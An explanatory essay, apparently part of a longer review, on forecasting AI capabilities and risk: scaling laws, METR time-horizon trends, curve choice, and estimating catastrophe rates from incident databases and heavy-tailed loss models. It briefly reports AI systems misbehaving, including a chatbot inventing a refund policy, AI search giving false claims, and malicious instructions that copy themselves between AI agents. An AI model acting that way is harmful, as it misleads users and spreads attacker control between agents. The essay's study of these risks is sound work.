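Performance on a task is hardest to predict when small models score close to zero, which is also the most important case for anyone worried about a sudden new ability. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on Delphi, the model family whose loss was so predictable. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A standard curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation predicted about half that score, an error of 13 points. Adding models with up to a tenth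 of the largest model's computation reduced the error only to 12 points.

The opposite error can be even larger. For Qwen2.5, another model family, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. When both small models score near zero, many different curves fit about equally well, so the data provide almost no basis for choosing between them.

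Van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by showing each model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models solve some problems. They fit accuracy to both the model's scale and the amount of help, then use the fitted curve to forecast accuracy with no help. Across several model families and tests, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the largest Delphi model, a variant in which a stronger model guides the answers came within 3 points.

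This is a big improvement, but it needs hints from worked solutions or a stronger model, and there may be neither for an ability that no AI system has yet. The main comparison also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. That is reasonable for a study of past models, but a forecaster doesn't know whether the next model will score zero too.

### From abilities to consequences

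In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a method that uses scaling laws to estimate when AI will reach human-level performance and transform the economy. The basic idea is that a model can do a piece of written work at a human level if nobody can distinguish its text from a person's. Convergence Analysis has explained the method in detail.

An ideal judge gains, on average, $L-E$ of evidence from each token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about $4.6/(L-E)$ tokens, since $\ln 100$ is about 4.6. Under the re-fitted equation, the judge would need about 30 tokens to detect Chinchilla.

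Suppose that transforming the economy requires a model to remain convincing for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long scientific paper. This would take about $10^{38}$ FLOPs under the re-fit and about $10^{41}$ under the original fit. A fitting program that stopped too early changes the answer by a factor of more than 1,000. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the difference is about four and a half years. Both figures are probably too high, because real judges are much worse than ideal ones. Both also require extending the curve more than a hundred trillion times beyond the computation used to train Chinchilla.

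Economic assumptions can matter more than the fit of the scaling law. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares results from three sets of inputs. Epoch's defaults, which include growth of 34–91% a year in spending on training, give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected spending to grow only 6–11% a year, and their inputs give 2065. Inputs from a group of experts give 2052.

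### What pre-training laws leave out

In most of these laws, $C$ includes only the computation used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe one particular pre-training method. Better methods can achieve the same loss with less computation. Under the re-fitted equation, a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's computation. If better methods halved the required computation every year, a training run five years from now would reach the loss that the old curve predicts for 32 times as much computation.

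After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. This training can make the model much better at mathematics or programming but no better at predicting ordinary text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training computation can perform very differently because of what developers do after pre-training.

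Developers can also use more computation when the model runs. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and a program can check the answers. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of finding a solution rises to 88%, although its loss stays the same. Reasoning models combine extra computation at this stage with reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on pre-training would have missed the faster progress that followed their arrival.

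Ignoring these improvements makes forecasts too pessimistic, but crediting them to pre-training makes forecasts too optimistic. For example, if a new model is better mainly because it makes 20 attempts instead of one, a forecaster who attributes the gain to its larger training run will expect too much from the next increase in $C$.

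## Extending capability trends through time

Forecasters can skip the difficult step of predicting abilities from loss by measuring abilities directly and extending the trend over time. They usually use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This method works reasonably well a few months ahead, but a forecast a few years ahead depends almost entirely on the estimated doubling time and the choice of curve.

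### From test results to a doubling time

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have results that a computer can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for most tasks is the average for the contractors who succeeded. The AI system tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

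$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that it reached 80% success on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

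The 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fits its trend line to the logarithms of the record horizons. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are much shorter, and the latest is 3.6 months. The table shows how much the doubling time matters, starting from a horizon of one hour in March 2025.

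| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 7 hours | 47 hours |
| November 2027 | 24 hours | 470 hours |
| November 2028 | 78 hours | 4,800 hours |

The last row is the difference between two weeks of full-time work and more than two years.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, along with the 3.6-month doubling time. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months requires a doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster trend was clearly more accurate, though it predicted too long a horizon.

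This comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks. The 27 hours comes from a new, harder set of tasks, and Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for these tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on most of the older tasks. If the estimates for the new tasks are 50% too high, the true horizon is 18 hours.

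Changing the tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A one-hour time horizon in March 2025 would grow to 13 hours by November 2026 at the old post-2023 rate and to 25 hours at the new one.

### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

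If METR overestimated how long every task takes humans by a factor of two, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Forecast dates would be off by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the latest rate.

Many of the known errors are of this fairly harmless kind. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

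An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose the most skilled people did the hardest tasks. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones could have, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon is growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

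Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly increased for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose steadily with length outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

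On the seven-month trend, the best systems passed between about 2022 and late 2024 through the easy range, where each doubling of the horizon required a smaller improvement. Some of the progress in those years was therefore less impressive than it looked. But the horizon has since grown faster, even though each doubling now requires a larger improvement. This suggests that progress in the underlying ability has sped up by more than the graph shows.

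Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can settle such questions, because no scale of AI capability has equal units as a thermometer does. The same results can look like acceleration when measured in hours, steady progress when measured in doublings, and something else when measured in units of difficulty. Lewis is right that "capability is growing exponentially" has no clear meaning without a scale. A forecast that an AI system will complete half of a specific set of 100-hour tasks by a certain date avoids most of this problem, because anyone can check it.

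*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line in METR's plot is almost a product of the method. Under the logistic model, each additional solved task multiplies the horizon, METR tends to add models that it expects to set records, and developers train for this kind of task. This may partly explain why the line is so straight, but it doesn't explain the rate of progress, because the logistic formula doesn't determine whether the horizon doubles in four months or four years.

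### Eight curves through the same data

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress: Epoch's general capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The slowest curve was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola:

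$$y = a + bt \qquad\qquad y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

Here $y$ is the measure and $t$ is time. For the time horizon, $y$ is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at $t_0$.

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to results up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the later results one at a time, refitting the curves after each. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch also checked whether removing any single result would change the ranking.

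On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

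Three of the four measures showed acceleration, but a single straight line fitted WeirdML best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

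The choice of curve barely affects the fit to the recent past but greatly changes the forecasts. The next table shows three curves that all pass through one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. After that, the first returns to a seven-month doubling time, the second keeps doubling every 4.2 months, and the third is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in November 2031.

| | Slows to 7 months | Steady doubling | Hyperbola |
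|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5.2 hours | 5.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 89 hours | 195 hours | 730 hours |
| November 2028 | 290 hours | 1,400 hours | 177,000 hours |

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so the forecasts for November 2028 range from seven weeks of work to almost 90 years. The longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, slightly closer to the steady curve. But the measurements could easily be wrong by more than the difference between 4.1 and 5.2 hours, so this is hardly evidence against the hyperbola.

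Epoch's validation gives little support for longer forecasts, because its main test only covered forecasts six months ahead. In 2025, METR preferred a steady exponential to a hyperbola because it fitted the data up to March of that year much better. That was sensible, but reasoning models were still new when those data ended.

Choosing between the curves therefore requires an argument about causes. AI that speeds up AI research could produce something like the hyperbola, at least for a while. Progress could slow if much of the recent improvement came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning's share of training computation rises from 1% to 50%, it has grown fiftyfold and can then at most double.

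### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a useful case because she published them with a range and revised them early. In January, she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra wrote in early March that she now expected more than 100 hours.

Cotra had good reasons to raise her forecast. METR's suite had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take a person weeks or months. She thought it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of fast progress.

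The 27-hour horizon METR reported in November is very close to her first forecast and far below her second. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, still within her original range, and will pass 100 hours around June 2027. Even if METR's figure is too low by a factor of 2.3, the horizon at the end of the year will be about 80 hours.

She seems to have overcorrected, though the change of tasks makes this uncertain. Her forecast was about tasks like those in the old suite, and she doubted that METR could measure such long horizons on it. Taken at face value, the two measurements imply that the horizon rose only from 12 hours to 27 in nine months. That is a doubling time of almost eight months, which contradicts METR's figure of 3.6. If METR's figure is right, a horizon of 27 hours in November implies one of only about five hours in February.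 Either the February estimate was too high, or the new suite gives lower horizons for the same ability.

A forecaster can reduce this kind of error by averaging a noisy measurement with the earlier trend. In February, the trend since 2023 implied a horizon of about 7.5 hours, while the measurement was 12. Averaging the two with equal weight on a logarithmic scale gives 9.5 hours. Ten more months of growth at the same trend would raise that to about 48 hours, twice Cotra's first median and half her second. Equal weights are easy to choose in hindsight, but some compromise was reasonable at the time because the measurement's wide confidence interval included values below the trend.

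Others had overestimated progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had the longest horizon that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was still about 50% faster than the historical rate, so it was right to expect some acceleration, but these expectations were too high too soon.

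### When the tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything in it, so it can show that a new system is good but not how good. The original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even the expanded suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

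The logistic formula shows why the estimates become so uncertain. Suppose a system solves 14 of the 20 longest tasks in a suite, each of which takes 16 hours. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, the system's 50% horizon would be about 45 hours. If it solved 17, the horizon would be about 134 hours. Solving three more tasks roughly triples the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task METR could test.

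The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would require 15,000 hours of skilled work, or more than seven years for one person. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those tasks would go from very hard to fairly easy for AI models within about a year and a half. Estimating the human times would be faster than measuring them, but the forecast would then depend partly on guesses.

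Task length also becomes less meaningful as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It looks for tasks that are hard to split, such as fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault. Such tasks are common at one hour but rare at a thousand hours. Cotra points out that people almost always divide a software project of several months into smaller pieces and share them out.

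If every long project could be split cleanly into shorter tasks, a system that reliably did 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing the pieces. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the underlying model. This alone could make a hyperbolic curve correct.

Cotra thinks that dividing a long project into separate pieces for AI agents probably won't fully work, since people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient, so they could write far more plans and records than a human team would. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about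 20 hours but could soon diverge, and forecasters would then have to specify which one they mean by "hours of human work".

### From test tasks to real work

Even a perfect forecast of METR's time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these areas.

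Work that requires judgement is harder to plot on the graph. Faisal says METR asked AI systems to design evaluations for its own research and had staff grade the results. None of the designs was good enough to use. A year earlier, every system was clearly below the required standard, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now around the borderline. Performance on such tasks may improve quickly, but METR has too few of them to fit a trend.

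Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. From the same models' scores on Epoch's index, he infers that their horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, in part because some of the tasks people give to AI at work may be impossible. If 15% of them are, a system has to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, this alone makes its 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. Correcting for this would still leave a gap of six or seven times.

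The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap is stable. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay any given ability in real work by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the horizon in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the delay will grow, and the trend on test tasks will become less and less useful for predicting when AI can do most of a company's research.

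## Estimating catastrophe rates from past AI incidents

Unlike capability trends, incident records describe harm that AI systems have already done. Two public databases collect these records, and both have grown fast. Their totals depend heavily on how the incidents were found, so dividing the totals by the number of years does not give a reliable estimate of risk.

### What counts as an incident

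The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, even if they aren't sure the event qualifies, and human editors accept or reject it under a growing set of rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of just over 750 incidents as of September 2024. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached at least 1828.

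Editors often add incidents long after they happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents added between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed faked election videos there and then searched older local news. Reading these counts as rates would imply that Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, suffers a tenth of the world's AI harm. Our World in Data (2025) warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that figures for past years also keep changing as editors find older cases.

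The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm.

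In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,000 two months earlier, an increase of roughly 34 a day. The AI Incident Database grew by about two a day between August and mid-November. Most of this difference must come from their methods, since both cover the same world.

The hazard category is broad. One November entry is a warning by Geoffrey Hinton and other experts that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival, and another is an Indian contract for surveillance satellites. Each adds one to the total, as a robotaxi crash does. A story that returns to the news after more than four days may also appear on the list again.

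### Incidents per use

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, because a country with twice as much traffic would have more deaths even if its roads were equally safe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar measure for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper about how to insure AI agents.

One index tracks AI incidents and another tracks AI usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages reports from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index averages numbers of users, messages, tokens processed and business spending on AI models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents relative to usage had fallen by about 80%.

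The direction of this result is fairly robust. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it fell in 44 of them. But how far it fell depends on which numbers they compare.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full incident index | Full usage index | 2023–2025 | −80% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | −91% |
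| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | −12.5% |

Only the last row compares two numbers for the same company's products, and it shows by far the smallest improvement. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a company that gets better at detecting misuse will record more of it.

Under-reporting could also explain part of the fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists cover a shrinking share of AI failures as these failures become routine. If the share of harms reaching the incident index had halved, the true fall would be about 60%. If that share had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, there would be no fall.

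A lower rate per use is good news for someone deciding whether to use AI, but it doesn't mean less harm in total. The incident index almost quadrupled in two years because use grew faster than incidents per use fell.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe means an event in which AI is the main cause of at least 1,000 deaths. None has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

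$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If no catastrophe has occurred in $T$ years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual rate is about $3/T$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With $T = 4$, the limit is 0.75 a year. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to one every 16 months on average. Lowering the limit to 1% a year by this method alone would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

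The count of zero also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. The AI Incident Database includes a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If the threshold were 100 deaths and the analyst blamed the AI, the count would be one, and the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 1.2 a year.

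The 0.75 figure is not an estimate of the risk. Most people have other reasons to think the rate is lower, such as the limited abilities of the systems in use for most of those years. But the quiet years add little to those reasons. Someone might think it equally likely that the annual risk is about 10% or about 0.1%. Four quiet years have a 67% chance in the first case and a 99.6% chance in the second, so seeing them lowers her probability for the higher risk only from 50% to 40%.

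Measuring exposure by use raises the limit. Suppose use grows 4.5-fold every year, roughly the rate Trout and colleagues found, and each use carries the same small risk. Next year's use would then be about 3.5 times the total for the last four years, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of about ten catastrophes next year instead of 0.75. If the risk per use falls as fast as incidents per use did in their full index, the limit is still about three.

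### Extinctions leave no record

If AI had already killed everyone, nobody would be around to add it to a database. Every observer therefore sees a record without extinctions, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a disaster has probability $P$, and observers survive it with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share that include the disaster is

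$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of leaving survivors, only 9% of surviving observers will find it in their past. If they took that frequency as the risk, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low. If nobody can survive the disaster, it never appears in anyone's past.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) and *Anthropically Blind* (King, 2023) deny that risk estimates should be biased by the fact that we could only have observed our own survival. Survival can still be informative. For example, someone might fire a six-chamber revolver at herself, not knowing whether it holds one bullet or five, and survive. Her chance of surviving was 5 in 6 with one bullet and 1 in 6 with five. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now consider one bullet five times as likely as five, even though she could never have observed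 her own death.

The critics seem right, at least for a period that began when the observers were already alive. The dispute hardly matters for AI yet. In the example with annual risks of 10% and 0.1%, the probability of the higher risk is 40% if survival counts as evidence and 50% if it doesn't. The shadow is also negligible for disasters that kill thousands or even millions of people, since almost everyone would survive to record them.

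### Extrapolating from smaller losses

An analyst with no catastrophes to count can look at how quickly smaller losses thin out. Suppose that among incidents costing more than $x_0$, losses follow a power law:

$$P(\text{loss above } x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Suppose 100 incidents in four years each cost more than $1 million, and the best estimate of $\alpha$ is 1.2. The standard error is about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.12, so the 95% range for $\alpha$ runs from 0.96 to 1.44. The table shows the extrapolation to a loss of $10 billion, which is 10,000 times the $1 million threshold.

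| $\alpha$ | Chance that a $1 million incident exceeds $10 billion | Average wait at 25 such incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 in 7,200 | 290 years |
| 1.20 | 1 in 63,000 | 2,500 years |
| 1.44 | 1 in 550,000 | 22,000 years |

The highest estimate is about 75 times the lowest, even though the power law is exactly right in this example and nothing changes over time. With 10,000 incidents, the highest would be about 1.5 times the lowest. But large AI incidents are not that common, and their costs are often unknown.

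The power law might also be wrong. With an $\alpha$ of 1.2, each tenfold increase in loss divides the chance by about 16. Suppose the tail bends slightly, so that the first tenfold increase divides the chance by 16, the second by 32, the third by 64 and the fourth by 128. A $10 billion loss is then 64 times less likely than under the straight power law. The analyst would be very unlikely to notice the bend, because 100 incidents would include, on average, only about 0.4 losses above $100 million under the straight power law and 0.2 under the bent one.

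Even the sizes of past incidents are hard to compare. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, including by severity. The MIT team was still testing whether the models could do this as consistently as human experts. Severity grades can help sort incidents, but fitting this power law requires losses measured in dollars or deaths.

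### What insurers infer

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing even as incidents per use fall. Their examples start in 2022 with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025, a solar company sued over false claims in Google's AI search results that had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. More recent cases include wrongful death suits against AI companies, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

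These cases suggest that the tail is getting heavier, but they don't establish it. If $\alpha$ stayed at 1.2 while the number of incidents almost quadrupled, the largest loss would still typically triple. The actual rise, from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions, is far greater, but it depends partly on which incident the list starts with. A list covering all kinds of AI would begin with a death, because an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

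Insurers mostly refuse to cover extreme losses. Current policies for AI agents have limits in the tens of millions of dollars and often exclude losses from a large outage at an AI provider. In the power-law example, the average loss from incidents above $1 million is $3.3 million if $\alpha$ is 1.44, $6 million if it is 1.2, and infinite if it is 0.96. If the insurer pays at most $50 million per incident, its average payment is between $2.9 million and $5.2 million across the same range. A limit therefore lets the insurer set a reasonable price without knowing the chance of a $10 billion loss, but someone else has to bear the losses above the limit.

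Trout and colleagues expect almost no private insurance for losses above about $50 billion. They suggest shared funds run by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. They also doubt that loss records can keep up with AI, so they want insurers to base prices partly on tests of each system. Their main precedent is nuclear power, where they report that by the 1970s insurers were estimating accident risks accurately from very little data, probably with help from engineers who inspected the plants.

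### Wars and epidemics

Wars and epidemics have much longer records than AI incidents. Cirillo and Taleb analysed wars over the past 2,000 years in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), and 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020).

An ordinary power law would allow a war to kill more people than exist. To avoid this, Cirillo and Taleb transform the number of deaths $Y$ into

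$$Z = L - H\ln\!\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the smallest death toll they include and $H$ is the world population. With a population of eight billion and a small $L$, a toll of 80 million becomes 80.4 million, so the transformation barely changes the events in the record. A toll of 7.9 billion becomes about 35 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. They fit a heavy tail to $Z$ and then convert the results back into deaths, which gives an average that is large but finite.

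Wars and epidemics have extremely heavy tails. The estimated average toll of large wars was well above the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that the fitted tail allows. Cirillo and Taleb also found no clear trend in the time between large wars, so they reject the claim that the long peace since 1945 shows a lasting decline in violence. If a war as deadly as World War II came once a century on average, there would be a 50% chance of seeing none in any 70-year period.

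The same mathematics would be much less informative for AI, because the AI record has nothing comparable to the Black Death or the two world wars. There is also a clear reason to expect heavy tails in data on pandemics and wars, since each infected person can infect several others and a small war can draw in more countries.

Some AI harms could spread in a similar way. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to another, and a criminal might use AI to design a pathogen. Past epidemics are probably a better guide than robotaxi crashes to the possible death toll from an AI-designed pathogen, but they are no help in estimating how much AI changes the chance of an attack. Combining 2,500 years of epidemics also means treating the Plague of Athens and COVID-19 as draws from the same distribution, even though vaccines can now limit epidemics and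 air travel can spread them faster.

### Ways the extrapolation can fail

AI systems with new abilities can cause losses that no earlier system could. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Incidents involving the chatbots of 2023 contain no information about how often people would misuse such a model.

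Suppose a new ability adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss. In the power-law example, this would raise the total annual risk of such a loss from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700. Yet ten years of data would have a 99% chance of containing no loss from the new ability. New abilities can also lower the risk. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos at first so that software companies could use it to fix flaws before attackers found them.

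**Correlated failure** is a concern because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs it $1 million. Half of that risk comes from the business's own mistakes and half from a fault in the model that would hit all 1,000 at once. In a typical year, five businesses lose $1 million each. In one year out of 200, all 1,000 do, for a total of $1 billion or slightly more.

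Four years of data have a 98% chance of containing only the separate failures. An analyst who treated these as independent would expect five a year and put the chance of 30 or more in one year below one in a trillion. In practice, shared faults may be less damaging than this. Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another company, and that AI companies often fix faults quickly. But so far they have seen only demonstrations of the most widespread kinds of attack, so the backups have not been seriously tested.

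Losses alone may not reveal a growing risk if they occur only above a threshold. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical model in which some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. The system is stable and the loss is zero until the property exceeds a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be enormous. The chance of a very large loss therefore depends on the chance of crossing the threshold.

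A flood wall is a similar case. Suppose the highest water level each year follows a bell curve with an average of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the wall is 8 metres high. The chance of a flood is about 1 in 740 per year. If the average rises to 6.5 metres, the chance becomes about 1 in 15. There will probably be no flood damage for several years after the rise, but anyone measuring the water level would notice the change.

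Perrier therefore recommends monitoring the property that drives the jump and keeping it well away from the threshold. This is sensible if someone can identify the property, but Perrier has no data from AI systems and doesn't specify what it would be. The model shows that a clean record can coexist with a high risk, but it gives no reason to think that AI is close to a threshold.

Under-reporting can make the estimated tail too heavy or too light. Suppose 1,000 incidents cost more than $1 million and 63 of those cost more than $10 million, which matches an $\alpha$ of 1.2. If journalists report half of the incidents above $10 million but only a tenth of the others, the record contains 32 of the larger incidents and 94 of the smaller ones. An analyst using this record would estimate $\alpha$ at 0.6 and predict about 30 times too many losses above $10 billion.

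Estimates will instead be too low if companies conceal their worst failures. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and companies have little reason to publicise a near miss. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information from courts. They recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, which would help with both problems.

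### Frequent, moderate harms

Incident data are much better suited to harms that happen often. Scams and impersonation were the largest category in the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, with 27 of the 148 new incidents. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) also ranks synthetic-media scams first for February to April, with 22 of 109. Other common cases include fake sexual images, invented legal citations and political misinformation. These records show that such harms recur in many countries, although Atherton warns against using the category totals to compare how common they are.

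The same kind of data can give a decent estimate of the rate if incidents are reported consistently and we know how much the AI is used. If an insurer sees 100 similar claims in a year, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 20% either way. The insurer can use that estimate to price next year's policies, as long as the way its customers use AI doesn't change too much.

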